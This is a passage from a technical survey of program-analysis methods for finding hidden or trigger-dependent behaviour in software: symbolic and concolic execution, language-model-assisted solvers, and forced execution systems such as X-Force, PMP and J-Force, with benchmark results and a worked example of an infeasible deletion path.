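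Newer software has closed some of these gaps. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes an existing Linux tool, CRIU, that saves a whole group of processes with their threads, open files and signal settings. Saving an entire virtual machine still takes much longer than the 4 milliseconds Moser and colleagues needed for one small process. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds for Firecracker, a common lightweight virtual machine. That is fast enough to save the state before each tool call, but the delays would soon add up if an analyst did it at every branch.

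The system also misses a branch if it depends on an input without a label. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) mentions malware that waits until the user has pressed a certain number of keys. The 2007 system did not label keyboard input, so it would not have saved a snapshot at that check. Moser and colleagues say that adding another source is easy, but somebody must first recognize that it is needed.

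The limit to linear relations is harder to remove. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda acknowledge that their prototype will never be able to reverse every operation. For example, it cannot reverse a one-way hash function, which turns data into a short value from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. They suggest that a person examine any program with many branches the system cannot reverse.

They also propose two ways to explore more branches. The first is a more powerful solver, which could handle operations on individual bits. MineSweeper, from the same period, combined real and symbolic execution to find the inputs that trigger a branch. The second is to change only the value being tested and leave related values unchanged, much as X-Force later forced branches without a valid input. This reaches more code, but the analyst no longer learns which input leads there, and the program may crash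 or do something it could never do in normal use.

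## MineSweeper and its successors: solving for the input that opens a branch

Rewinding a program shows what the other branch does, but the program reaches that branch using values the analysis system wrote into its memory. MineSweeper, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University built independently of Moser and colleagues, instead works out the input that leads to the branch and runs the program on it from the start. Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2008) describe the system in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*. Unlike the Vienna prototype, MineSweeper could also solve non-linear formulas and reverse operations on individual bits.

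### Running a program on unknowns

Symbolic execution, which King described in 1976, runs a program on symbols instead of values. Suppose the input is an unknown x and the program sets y to x + 3. The engine (the software that does the analysis) records y as "x + 3". If the program then tests whether y is greater than 10, the engine analyzes both outcomes, recording the requirement x + 3 > 10 for one and x + 3 ≤ 10 for the other. All the requirements recorded along a path must hold at once, and together they are called its path condition.

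For the first side, a solver might return x = 8, which a tester can use as an input. If the solver proves that no values fit, the path is infeasible. Most engines use an SMT solver, which can handle arithmetic and arrays as well as plain logic.

Concolic execution does this during a run on real values. *Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits DART, a testing system from 2005, with introducing it. Suppose the first run of the parcel-price function prices an express parcel of weight 12 for a member. Its path condition is weight > 10, express and member. The engine keeps the first condition and reverses the second, which gives weight > 10 and not express. The solver returns a matching parcel, perhaps one of weight 11 sent by standard post, and the engine runs the function on it. Seven runs after the first can cover the other seven paths, including the one where a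 member pays minus 1, but someone still has to notice that this price is wrong.

The real values also help when the program calls something the engine cannot turn into a formula, because the engine can make the call with the real value and continue. But it then treats that value as fixed, so it may miss a path that needs a different one.

### What the analyst supplies

Treating everything in a Windows program as unknown would make MineSweeper's formulas enormous, so the analyst first chooses trigger types, such as the clock, the keyboard, the network or the result of a particular library function. The analyst must also specify where each input arrives in memory. For example, Windows programs can read the time by calling GetLocalTime, which fills in a 16-byte record, and MineSweeper gives each of those bytes its own symbol.

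If an analyst does not know what the trigger might be, MineSweeper can monitor the program, list the inputs it reads and prompt the analyst about each one. The analyst still has to recognise the right input, as with the labels in the 2007 system, but can now pick it from a list.

MineSweeper runs the program in Qemu, the same PC emulator that Moser and colleagues used. It handles an instruction symbolically only if the instruction uses a symbol, and runs the rest on ordinary values. At every branch that depends on a symbol, it writes one path condition for each outcome and passes both to the solver STP. If STP finds values that satisfy a path's condition, MineSweeper queues the path for further exploration. If STP proves that none exist, MineSweeper discards the path. If STP runs out of time or memory, MineSweeper moves on without knowing whether the path is feasible.

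Path explosion affects this method too, so MineSweeper orders its queue to try branches it has not yet taken before repeating a loop. It runs the program again for each path instead of returning to a snapshot, because the researchers found this simpler than saving and restoring all of the program's state.

Once it has a solution, MineSweeper starts the original program, intercepts its calls to the clock or the network, and returns the solver's values instead of the real ones. The program then runs normally, and the analyst can record its effects as in any other sandbox run.

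### One minute in a year

The paper's example is a short program modelled on the MyDoom worm. It reads the local time and floods a website with traffic only at 10:06 on 9 November. The program checks the day, hour, month and minute, in that order, and stops at the first mismatch.

| Path condition | What the program does |
|---|---|
| day ≠ 9 | Ends |
| day = 9, hour ≠ 10 | Ends |
| day = 9, hour = 10, month ≠ 11 | Ends |
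| day = 9, hour = 10, month = 11, minute ≠ 6 | Ends |
| day = 9, hour = 10, month = 11, minute = 6 | Starts the attack |

A 365-day year has 525,600 minutes, so a test at a randomly chosen minute has a 1 in 525,600 chance of triggering the attack. Trying every minute in turn, at ten seconds per run, could take 61 days. The solver finds the trigger time without searching, because the last path condition consists of four equations that each give one of its numbers. MineSweeper then sets the clock to that time, and the attack starts.

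The difficulty therefore depends on how complicated the checks are, and hardly at all on how rarely they succeed. If the program also required a particular year, only one minute would ever trigger the attack, but the solver would have just one more equation to solve.

Even before the rerun, a condition on the month, day, hour and minute looks odd in a program with no obvious need for a schedule. TriggerScope, a later system for Android apps, uses symbolic execution to judge whether a condition is odd in this way.

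But the formula contains only the conditions the program tests. Nothing in the first row of the table prevents the solver from returning day 0 or day 200, which no real clock would report. That is harmless here because the program just ends. In general, though, the analyst has to add real-world limits to the formula or check that the solution respects them. Otherwise, the rerun may show something that could never happen.

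### Four pieces of malware

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on two email worms, a commercial program that records keystrokes, and a tool for flooding websites.

| Program | Trigger | Branches on the trigger | Total time | Solver time | Instructions run symbolically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom | Date | 11 | 28 min | 2.2 min | 0.00136% |
| NetSky | Date and hour | 6 | 9 min | 0.3 min | 0.00040% |
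| Perfect Keylogger | Window title | 2 | 2 min | under 0.1 min | 0.00508% |
| TFN | Network command | 14 | 21 min | 6.5 min | 0.00052% |

Even for Perfect Keylogger, which has the highest share in the last column, only about one instruction in 20,000 involved a symbol. The method was practical on whole Windows programs in the 2000s because nearly all of the code was unrelated to the trigger and could run as usual.

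NetSky attacked between 6 and 9 in the morning on 26 February 2004. MineSweeper found that the worm checked the day, then the month, then the year, and then ran three checks of the hour. If any part of the date was wrong, or all three hour checks failed, the worm read the clock again and repeated the process. An ordinary sandbox run on any other day would have shown it waiting. For MyDoom, MineSweeper recovered two attack dates, 1 and 3 February 2004, and the date the worm was set to stop spreading, 12 February.

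Perfect Keylogger starts recording when the title of the current window contains a chosen word. MineSweeper was very slow at first because comparing text letter by letter created a branch for every letter, as it had for Moser and colleagues. After the researchers replaced the library function that does the comparison with a short description of its result, the analysis took two minutes. Someone has to write such a description by hand, but it then works for every program that uses the function.

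TFN waits for commands from the network. MineSweeper found the command values that TFN accepts, though only in a version the researchers had ported from Linux to Windows.

Brumley and colleagues confirmed that MineSweeper had found all the known triggers in the two worms and the keylogger. For the worms, they could compare the dates with an anti-virus company's descriptions. This is good evidence that the answers were right, but it is little guide to how often the method would fail on an unfamiliar program. The researchers already knew what to expect from the four programs they tested, and four is a small sample next to the 308 that Moser and colleagues ran.

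### A benchmark of hidden markers

When an engine covers only part of a real program, it can be hard to tell what stopped it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, therefore wrote 62 tiny C and C++ programs, each built around one known difficulty. The researchers call these programs logic bombs, but the hidden code is harmless and only returns a special value. A tool solves a program if it produces an input that makes the program return that value when the researchers run it.

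The researchers collected 12 difficulties from earlier papers. Nine make it hard to build or solve the right formula, and the other three (loops, cryptographic functions and library calls) create too many paths. They tested three free tools, giving each five minutes per program. KLEE works on source code, while angr and Triton work on compiled programs.

| Difficulty | Programs | angr | KLEE | Triton |
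|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input chooses a position in memory | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Input travels by an indirect route, such as a file | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Library function processes the input | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Decimal numbers | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input decides where the program jumps | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Result too large for its number type | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Input overruns the memory reserved for it | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
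| Condition on something not declared as an input | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threads running in parallel | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loops | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input used to look something up on the machine | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cryptographic functions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **62** | **21** | **9** | **3** |

The best tool found about a third of the markers, in programs of at most a few dozen lines. More time made little difference. angr solved 16 programs with one minute for each, 21 with five minutes, and the same 21 with half an hour. KLEE and Triton got the same scores at one minute as at five.

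Some of the failures came from missing features in the tools. KLEE did not support C++, so it could not solve the programs that used certain C++ data structures. angr probably failed on three programs with decimal numbers only because it could not handle the library function that converts text to a decimal. Developers can fix gaps like these, and the scores are for particular versions from 2017.

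Two of the rows with no successes are especially relevant to dormant paths. One of the seven programs with an undeclared input returns its marker only if it has a particular process ID. All the tools treated the command-line text as the unknown, so none looked for a process ID. An analyst using MineSweeper could have named it as a trigger type. These zeros are partly due to the test's set-up, but they also show that tools can miss a path when nobody thinks of the input that opens it.

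The other row concerns the state of the machine. One example program returns its marker only if the input is the name of an existing file. Reasoning about the program's code cannot reveal which files are on the disk. The Kriz virus also checked whether a file existed, but it always looked for the same name, so the result depended on the machine.

Each benchmark program isolates one difficulty as far as possible. A path through a real program may contain several, and an engine has to get past all of them, so these scores could easily overstate how well the tools work on real programs.

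### Language models in place of the solver

A conventional engine has to translate the program into formulas, including every library call and every exchange with the operating system, and then solve those formulas. Both jobs are hard. Since 2025, several groups have given parts of one or both to a language model, which can work directly from the source code. But the model's answer may be wrong, whereas a solver's answer is reliable if the formula is correct.

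Li, Meng and Duck (2025), in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, replaced the solver with a language model. Their system, AutoExe, divides a program into pieces according to which statements a path goes through, and removes code that doesn't affect the property being checked. It then uses the model to judge whether the property always holds for each piece. One piece can cover any number of loop iterations.

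Li and colleagues give the example of a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and is claimed never to return a result larger in size than the original. The claim is false, because 1.5 becomes 2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was wrong about the claim when it received the whole function, but right when it received only the piece that handles numbers ending in .5. Li and colleagues suspect that, when given the whole function, the model was reasoning about what the function was supposed to do. This error matters for dormant code, where the purpose suggested by the rest of a program may be a poor guide to what one branch does.

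AutoExe was slightly more accurate than asking a model about the whole program at once. Across seven openly available models, it gave the right verdict on an average of 91.1% of 85 Python programs, compared with 86.4% for the simpler method. On 31 harder examples in Python and C, the averages were 72.4% and 65.9%. Dividing the code into pieces helped more with large programs. Li and colleagues took five known bugs in programs for X11, a graphics system, and gave two small models either the relevant source files, the relevant functions or AutoExe's pieces. The models found none of the bugs from the files, one from the functions and three from the pieces.

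These figures measure correct verdicts, so they cannot be compared with a gain in coverage. AutoExe does not run the program. Li and colleagues tested it on ordinary programming exercises and accidental bugs, without deliberately hidden triggers.

*Large Language Model-Driven Concolic Execution for Highly Structured Test Input Generation* (Tu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Cottontail, which keeps the concolic loop and uses a language model mainly for solving. Cottontail targets parsers, programs that read a structured format. A conventional solver can satisfy every condition on a path and still produce text that breaks the format's rules, so the parser rejects it. Cottontail uses the model to generate an input that meets the conditions and follows those rules, with a conventional solver as a fallback.

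Tu and colleagues report that Cottontail achieved 14.15% more line coverage than SymCC, a conventional concolic engine, on eight parsing libraries, although the totals in their results give about 16.5%. Either figure is a moderate gain. The libraries were ordinary ones, so the test doesn't show how Cottontail would perform on a hidden trigger.

### Conditions in plain English

Luo and colleagues went further with ConcoLLMic, which uses a model both to state the conditions for reaching a branch and to find an input that meets them. A model first adds logging statements to the source code so that each run records which blocks it executed. After a run, one agent reads the executed code, chooses a branch the run did not take, and writes down the conditions for taking it as a formula, code or plain English. A second agent looks for an input that meets those conditions, and can run Python scripts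 or call a conventional solver, Z3, to help. ConcoLLMic then runs the program on that input and keeps it if it reaches the intended lines or any other new code.

One of their examples uses a loop to count the numbers that a computer can represent between two decimals, and reports a bug if there are 20 or fewer. The first run used 1.00 and 1.00001, which have 84 such numbers between them (counting the first). A conventional engine would run the loop 84 times and collect conditions each time. The first agent instead wrote that the range must contain at most 20 representable numbers. The second wrote a short script to count 20 steps up from 1.0, got 1.000002384185791, and used that as the end of the range, which triggered the bug.

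In another example, ConcoLLMic reached a line of code by changing the program's environment. The line is in the calculator program bc and runs only when a request for memory fails, which almost never happens in a test. ConcoLLMic wrote a substitute for the memory function that fails after a set number of requests, then ran bc with it, and the line ran. No ordinary input to bc would have done this, but a real machine can run out of memory, so the path is feasible.

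The researchers compared ConcoLLMic with several conventional tools on eight real programs written in C or C++. The other tools ran for 48 hours, while ConcoLLMic stopped once it had gone 30 minutes without reaching new code, usually after two to six hours.

| Compared with | Kind of tool | Extra branches ConcoLLMic covered, on average |
|---|---|---|
| KLEE | Symbolic | 233% |
| KLEE-Pending | Symbolic | 135% |
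| SymCC | Concolic | 130% |
| SymSan | Concolic | 115% |
| AFL++ | Coverage-guided fuzzer | 81% |

These are large gains, though some come from programs that the other tools could barely run. None of the symbolic or concolic tools supported libsoup, which takes its input from the network, and their support for C++ was incomplete. AFL++ also covered more of libyaml than ConcoLLMic did, and the difference between ConcoLLMic and SymCC on confetti could have been due to chance. ConcoLLMic showed no drop in performance on confetti and one other program, both newer than the model's training data, which makes it less likely that the model had simply memorised the code.

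ConcoLLMic also found 11 previously unreported bugs, six of which the five conventional tools missed. It worked on programs that mix languages, such as Python with C, and the researchers found no existing tool to compare it with on those programs.

ConcoLLMic generates inputs slowly, at an average of 69 seconds and $0.21 each, while SymCC produced more than 700 for bc in one minute. But ConcoLLMic needed only 31 inputs, about $6 and 32 minutes, to match the final coverage of the best symbolic or concolic competitor on each program. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so a newer model would probably do better.

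Luo and colleagues also examined 50 failed attempts on an audio program, oggenc. In 36%, the target was unreachable, for instance because the code was switched off when the program was built. In another 30%, the program crashed on a bug before reaching the target. The agents misstated the conditions in 24%, and in 6% the input did not match the conditions they had written. Because ConcoLLMic runs every input, an agent's mistake wastes an attempt and may leave a path unexplored, but it does not put a false effect in the log.

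Their evaluation covered ordinary software and accidental bugs. An agent that chooses which branches to try may reach high total coverage and still miss the one check that controls a deletion.

### Helping the conventional engine

*Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to prepare the program and leaves the solving to KLEE, an established engine. The system learns ways of rewriting code on small programs, stores them as a library of skills, and has an agent apply them to larger programs before KLEE runs. On 32 real programs, again ordinary software, this raised KLEE's line coverage to 3.69 times its former level on average and cut the solver time per query by a factor of 123. It also led to the discovery of 21 previously unknown bugs in the Linux kernel.

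*Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) comes closest to a test on hidden triggers. Its system, GORDIAN, uses a language model to write extra code for the parts of a program that a solver handles badly. The test used LogicBombs, a set of 53 small programs like those of Xu and colleagues. Each program has one path to a marker and one harmless path around it.

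GORDIAN reached the marker in up to 50 of the 53 programs (94.3%), and ConcoLLMic reached it in 33 to 35 (62.3% to 66.0%). Three versions of KLEE with different solvers had only 15 successes in common. GORDIAN's 50 included every program that KLEE or ConcoLLMic solved, plus nine that neither solved.

These scores are much better than those from 2017, though the two sets of programs are not identical. A system that combines a conventional solver with a language model can often handle conditions that stop the solver alone. But the programs are still tiny, and the marker is the only thing in them to find. Xu and colleagues also published their programs on GitHub, so a model may have seen very similar ones in training. None of these tests involved finding a trigger among thousands of innocent checks in a large package.

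### Conditions that nobody can solve

No tool can find every trigger in every program, however much solvers and models improve. Brumley and colleagues point out that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer in all cases. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

A program that runs a calculation and then prints a greeting will reach the greeting only if the calculation stops. A tool that could always tell whether a piece of code will ever run could therefore also tell whether any calculation stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

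This result concerns all possible programs and does not imply that any particular one is hard to analyze. NetSky's clock checks took nine minutes. In practice, an engine usually reaches its time limit or runs out of memory long before the theoretical limit matters. It matters whether the analyst is told when this happens, because "no trigger found" is much stronger evidence if the engine finished every path than if it abandoned half of them.

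Other conditions are clear but impractical to solve. Brumley and colleagues give the example of a program that applies a one-way hash function to its input and compares the result with a stored value. The engine can express the path condition, but the solver will run out of time. The signature check in the XZ Utils backdoor posed a similar obstacle. Such a comparison is not suspicious in itself, since ordinary login software checks passwords in much the same way.

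The obstacle grows with the number of possible inputs. One of Xu and colleagues' cryptographic programs takes its secret from a single character. All three tools failed on it, yet a tester could find the answer by trying every character. This forward search is infeasible against a long random key.

When the solver fails to find an input, the analyst still knows where the branch is and what it compares. Brumley and colleagues suggest that the engine could then continue as if the condition were met. If the code that follows does not depend on the missing input, it can run normally. The analyst then sees what that code does, but does not know whether any real input reaches it.

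## X-Force and PMP: forcing a branch without a valid input

When neither an analyst nor a solver can find an input that opens a branch, forced execution can still send the program down it.

*X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a system of this kind for Windows programs. X-Force needs neither source code nor valid input. It first runs the program normally, supplying random data when the program reads input. It then reruns the program many times, forcing a few branches in each run. The program's own values determine the remaining branches.

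### Repairing memory

Code behind a forced branch often depends on setup that the program skipped. In the paper's example, a program creates a record only if its input meets one condition, and fills in the record only if the input meets another. If the first condition fails and X-Force forces the second, the program tries to write to a record that does not exist. The variable that should hold the record's address still holds 0, and writing there would normally crash the program.

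When an instruction would crash because memory is missing, X-Force supplies that memory so the run can continue. Peng and colleagues first tried ending the run at each crash, but crashes were very common without real inputs. Skipping the faulty instruction did not work either, because later instructions then failed.

1. As the program runs, X-Force tracks which stored addresses are copies of one another or differ only because the program added or subtracted something. The researchers call each such group a linear set.
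2. Before the program reads or writes memory, X-Force checks that the address is valid.
3. If it is not, X-Force allocates a new block of memory.
4. It then changes every address in the group to point into the new block, keeping the distances between them.

Suppose the program has passed a copy of the missing record's address to a function, which tries to write to a field four bytes into the record. Since the record's address is 0, the write goes to address 4, which is invalid. X-Force allocates a block at, say, address 5,000, then changes the original address and its copy to 5,000 and the field's address to 5,004. When the program later looks up the record through the original address, it finds what the function wrote.

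Moser and colleagues also changed related values together, but they chose values that satisfied the branch condition. X-Force only makes the addresses consistent with each other and does not change the input that the condition depends on.

Other problems need simpler repairs. If the program opens a file that does not exist, X-Force lets it continue with random contents. It skips divisions by zero, limits the length of loops that depend on the input, and skips calls to a function that has been calling itself for too long. It also runs threads one after another, so it cannot show behaviour that depends on their timing.

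### Choosing which branches to force

After each run, X-Force checks the branches that came after the last one it forced and may add one to its list of branches to force. It uses taint tracking to identify branches that depend on the program's input and considers only those. Peng and colleagues offer three search strategies.

- Linear search forces a branch only if no earlier run has covered its other side. The number of runs grows in proportion to the size of the program.
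- Quadratic search looks harder at runs that reveal a new destination for an indirect call, which is a function call whose destination the program works out as it runs. The number of runs can grow with the square of the program's size.
- Exponential search tries every combination of branches. This is affordable only for a small part of a program that the analyst has picked out.

The malware experiments used linear search. It avoids path explosion by skipping most combinations of branches, so it can miss an effect that needs two particular branches in the same run.

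### What X-Force reached

Peng and colleagues measured X-Force's coverage on 12 ordinary programs from SPEC2000, a standard benchmark set that includes a compiler and a file compressor. In 11 of them, X-Force covered every instruction that the benchmark's own test inputs covered, plus others. On the compiler, gcc, it covered 227,546 instructions, while all the test inputs together covered 157,451.

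The exception was perlbmk, a Perl interpreter, where X-Force covered 33,643 instructions and the test inputs covered 55,964. Much of its code runs only after it has read a Perl script and built a structured representation of it. Forcing branches did not produce enough different structures.

The researchers also ran S2E, a symbolic execution system, on six of the programs, and it covered 1% to 34% of their basic blocks. For four of the programs, they gave S2E only 64 bytes of unknown input. A longer input might have helped, but S2E was already getting stuck in the code that reads the input.

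X-Force is built on the monitoring tool Pin and executed instructions 473 times more slowly than Pin alone. Analyzing gcc took 48 hours and 26,606 runs. On average, X-Force forced only 13 of the roughly 30,000 branches that gcc went through in a run.

The malware test was smaller, with ten samples. The researchers counted the places in each program that called a Windows library function, since these calls show what a program does to the machine. Ordinary runs reached 1,093 of these places across the ten samples, and X-Force reached 3,870.

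One sample, PWSteal.F, steals passwords saved in web browsers. It first checks that there are saved passwords, so the sandbox service Anubis recorded it reading some files and settings but doing nothing that looked malicious. X-Force forced execution past the checks and exposed the theft in 30 runs.

Another program, dg003.exe, takes commands from a remote server. X-Force ran it 800 times in about five hours and found several actions missing from an earlier report by human analysts, including one that deletes every file on the disk. Peng and colleagues had no valid command to test, because the server was no longer active and they thought a solver could not reverse the private algorithm that decodes the commands. A valid command could probably trigger the deletion, because the code chooses that action according to a command number received over the network, but the researchers inferred this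 from the program's structure and did not test it with a command.

X-Force recorded the program's calls to the deletion function, along with the names of real files on the test machine, but did not delete the files.

### PMP: preparing memory in advance

X-Force is slow mainly because it has to track every instruction that might copy or change an address. *PMP* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) removes this work by preparing the memory before the program starts. It works on Linux programs and uses X-Force's search strategies.

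PMP reserves a block of memory starting at address 0 and fills it with addresses that point back into the block. It also fills the program's uninitialized variables with such addresses. If the program follows an invalid address, it will nearly always land in the block, and following a value stored there as an address leads back into the block, so PMP does not have to repair anything during the run.

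Filling the block with zeros would also prevent most crashes, but every uninitialized address would lead to the same place. The program could then store a file name through one variable and overwrite it through an unrelated one. PMP avoids most of these collisions by choosing the addresses at random.

The guarantee is probabilistic because two random choices can coincide. PMP used a 4-megabyte block, which has room for 524,288 eight-byte addresses, so two unrelated variables have a 1 in 524,288 chance of receiving the same address. There is about the same chance that an address is so close to the end of the block that reading the next field would fall outside it.

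These chances are for a single pair or a single access, and a large program has many of both. With 1,000 independently filled variables, there are 499,500 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair collides is about 61%. Most collisions would do no harm, because one variable can affect the other only if the program uses both in the same run.

To reduce the risk further, PMP runs each path in two processes with different random values and keeps a result only if both agree. If the chance of a wrong result in one process is *p*, the chance that both are wrong is *p*², provided the errors are independent. They are not always independent, because a program may itself set two unrelated addresses to 0 before replacing them later. If a forced branch skips the replacement, the two addresses collide in both processes.

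Agreement between the two processes also does not show whether the path is feasible, since both take the same forced branches. The probabilities cover only errors in memory.

### How PMP compares with X-Force

The PMP paper compares X-Force and PMP on the SPEC2000 programs, using linear search for both. It compares their errors by examining dependences, where one instruction reads data that another wrote. If the two instructions treat the data as different types, such as a number and an address, the dependence must be false.

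| Average over 12 programs | X-Force | PMP |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per second | 0.15 | 12.6 |
| Instructions covered | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Basic blocks covered | 81.0% | 79.1% |
| Runs that failed | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Dependences with mismatched types | 19.6% | 2.6% |

PMP was 84 times faster than X-Force, with about the same coverage and far fewer false dependences. It analyzed gcc in 58 minutes, compared with four days for X-Force.

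A separate test on mcf, another of the programs, measured the error that comes from memory alone. The researchers forced each system to follow the exact path of an ordinary run, so no path was infeasible. On the smallest input, the ordinary run had 1,847 dependences, and PMP found them all with no false ones. X-Force missed 17 and reported 28 false ones because it does not track addresses inside library functions. A block filled with zeros led to four misses and five false reports.

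Both systems covered only about half of gcc's instructions in this comparison. Wei You and colleagues traced the problem to linear search. In their example, a function calls the same check on each of its two arguments, and the check ends the program if an argument is empty. Linear search forces the check to pass for the first argument. It then counts both outcomes of the check as covered and does not force it again, so the second argument fails, the program ends, and the code after the checks never runs. Agent tools often check several arguments this way, so the same problem could easily affect them.

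Wei You and colleagues ran 400 Linux malware samples from 2016 to 2018 for five minutes each. They counted distinct sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system), treating sequences more than 90% alike as the same. PMP found an average of 133 per sample and X-Force found 67. Four systems that did not force branches, including a version of the Cuckoo sandbox with a faster clock and a disguised virtual machine, averaged between 39 and 53.

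PMP outperformed X-Force partly because it completed runs 9.8 times faster on these samples. In one case, X-Force could have reached the same behaviour but ran out of time.

In another case, ransomware encrypted files only when given the correct command-line arguments. Cuckoo recorded 12 sequences and PMP recorded 301, including the replacement of the machine's list of user accounts with an encrypted copy.

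The PMP paper describes its overall result as 98% more malicious behaviours than X-Force, but this figure counts sequences of system calls. The paper does not report how many of them were harmful or how many a real input could cause. Its four case studies are better evidence because they explain what the code does and what condition triggers it.

### A deletion that cannot happen

The following harmless function is meant to delete a report after a chosen number of days.

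```python
def tidy(path, keep_days):
    keep_days = max(keep_days, 30)
    if keep_days < 7:
        os.remove(path)
        return "deleted"
    return "kept"
```

The first line raises any number below 30 to 30. The next line deletes the file if the number is below 7, which is now impossible. A developer could easily write code like this by accident, for instance by raising the minimum from 1 day to 30 and forgetting to remove the old branch.

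| Run | Number given | Number at the branch | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 90 | None |
| Ordinary | 3 | 30 | None |
| Forced | 3 | 30 | Deletes the file |

The log is accurate, because the forced run does delete the file. But no number that a user or an agent could supply would cause the deletion. The path requires a number that is both at least 30 and less than 7, so a symbolic engine would discard the path as infeasible.

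Some forced runs fail in a way that reveals the problem to the analyst. According to You and colleagues, most of the failed runs in their SPEC2000 test failed because the search had forced the program into a branch that always ends in failure, such as the response to a corrupted stack. The forced deletion in the example ends normally, so the analyst gets no such warning.

Even when a path is feasible, part of the logged effect can be artificial. Suppose a tool gets the name of the file to delete from a settings file that is missing from the sandbox. X-Force would supply random contents, and the log would show an attempt to delete a file with a meaningless name. The deletion code may be reachable, but the log doesn't show which files are at risk. Peng and colleagues discuss a similar case in which malware redirects a random website address because the real list of addresses is missing. They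 argue that the address doesn't matter as long as the analyst learns about the redirection. That is reasonable for identifying malware, but someone who writes approval rules for a tool may need to know whether it deletes its own temporary files or the user's documents.

### What a forced result is worth

Forced execution does not have to solve branch conditions, which is the hardest part of symbolic execution. Branches that depend on a date, a password or a one-way hash are equally easy to force. However, forcing a branch does not show whether the code behind it can run in a normal execution.

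Peng and colleagues acknowledge that X-Force can follow infeasible paths, but give two main reasons why this may matter little. First, X-Force forces very few branches, and most of those it forced in linear searches check ordinary conditions that can usually be met, such as whether the user has supplied an argument or whether a file has opened. Second, some uses, such as mapping which functions call which, do not depend much on the exact path.

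Neither reason is enough when the finding is a deletion. A tool can delete a file only if the path to the deletion is feasible, and a single forced branch was enough to produce the false finding above. Peng and colleagues suspected that many forced paths are feasible and planned to check them with a symbolic engine, but they did not measure how many are in their paper.

A deletion seen only in a forced run therefore needs separate confirmation. The analyst knows which branches the system forced and can look for an input or machine setting that would satisfy them. If one exists, running the unmodified tool under those conditions will show whether the deletion happens and what it affects. If a solver proves that none exists, the analyst can dismiss the finding for that version of the tool. If the solver reaches no result, somebody has to read the code. In the meantime, it is sensible to require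 approval for the call, since a false finding would then cause at most an unnecessary approval prompt.

### JavaScript: J-Force

Most agent tools are written in Python or JavaScript. X-Force and PMP work on machine code, so running them on a Python tool would force branches in the Python interpreter rather than in the tool itself. X-Force's poor result on perlbmk, which is also an interpreter, suggests that this would not work well. Researchers have therefore built separate systems for scripts.

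*J-Force* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2017) adapted forced execution to JavaScript in a web browser. It forces branches, runs code that normally waits for an event such as a mouse movement or a timer, and runs error handlers even if no error has occurred.

Scripts rarely handle memory addresses directly, so J-Force repairs missing values and page elements instead. If a forced branch leaves a variable empty, J-Force searches the script for other values the variable could have held and picks one with the features the code needs. If the script tries to access a missing part of the web page, such as a button, J-Force creates it and keeps it for later runs.

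J-Force covered 95% of the code in 100 scripts from popular websites, while Jalangi, a concolic engine, covered less than 68%. Much of the difference came from code that waits for events, which Jalangi did not explore. J-Force took 2 to 8 times as long as an ordinary run, and Jalangi took 10 to 10,000 times as long.

Kim and colleagues also tested 50 samples from exploit kits, which are packages of code that attack visitors' browsers. They report that J-Force exposed the hidden code in 41, although the figures for the individual kits add up to 43. An ordinary run exposed it in three. The samples it missed used Visual Basic, which J-Force does not support.

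The largest test of J-Force covered 12,132 Chrome extensions. J-Force found 322 that inserted advertisements and 30 that sent out sensitive information such as passwords, while the best of three earlier systems found 195 and 14. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the additional findings they confirmed without forcing, so some could come from infeasible paths.

### Python: supplying the missing values

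Two earlier Python systems are designed to run a piece of code without the project it came from. They generate whatever the code needs to run. Unlike PyFEX, the path-merging system for Python packages, they do not override the code's branches.

*LExecutor* (Souza and Pradel, 2023) uses a small language model trained to guess missing values. When the code uses a variable or function that does not exist, the model predicts one of 23 kinds of value, such as a negative integer or a non-empty list, and LExecutor inserts a fixed example of that kind. Every non-empty string is the letter "a", so LExecutor cannot supply a valid email address or file path.

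*Treefix* (Souza and Pradel, 2025) instead uses a general language model to write a few lines of code that run before the fragment. The model first defines everything that is missing, then corrects its definitions if the code crashes, and finally writes alternatives to reach lines that have not run. In one example, a fragment checks whether an email address contains an "@". LExecutor ran 30% of the fragment's lines before crashing. Treefix ran all of them by supplying an address with an "@", one without, a definition for a missing function, and a function that raises an error.

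Souza and Pradel tested both systems on 1,000 functions from open-source projects and 462 code fragments from Stack Overflow. SelfPiCo is a competing system that also uses a language model.

| Lines run | Open-source functions | Stack Overflow fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 4% | 44% |
| LExecutor | 52% | 65% |
| SelfPiCo | 59% | 75% |
| Treefix, best single run | 76% | 72% |
| Treefix, all runs | 84% | 82% |

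These figures are for coverage of short pieces of code, so they are not comparable with X-Force's or PMP's coverage of whole programs. Treefix used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

The LExecutor paper warns that LExecutor cannot guarantee that a run could occur in practice. The paper also uses it to compare functions before and after 1,635 changes to five projects, which could help check a tool update. LExecutor found 13 changes that altered the result and 567 that did not appear to. In the other 1,055 cases, at least one version crashed, and the paper draws no conclusion because an unrealistic value might have caused the crash.

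Invented values can hide real effects as well as create false ones. If the missing function deletes a file, either system may replace it with a harmless substitute. The line that calls it will then count as covered, but the sandbox will not record a deletion. To detect the deletion attempt, an analyst would have to keep the real function or make the substitute record each call. Treefix at least writes its invented values as ordinary Python, so a reviewer can read them.

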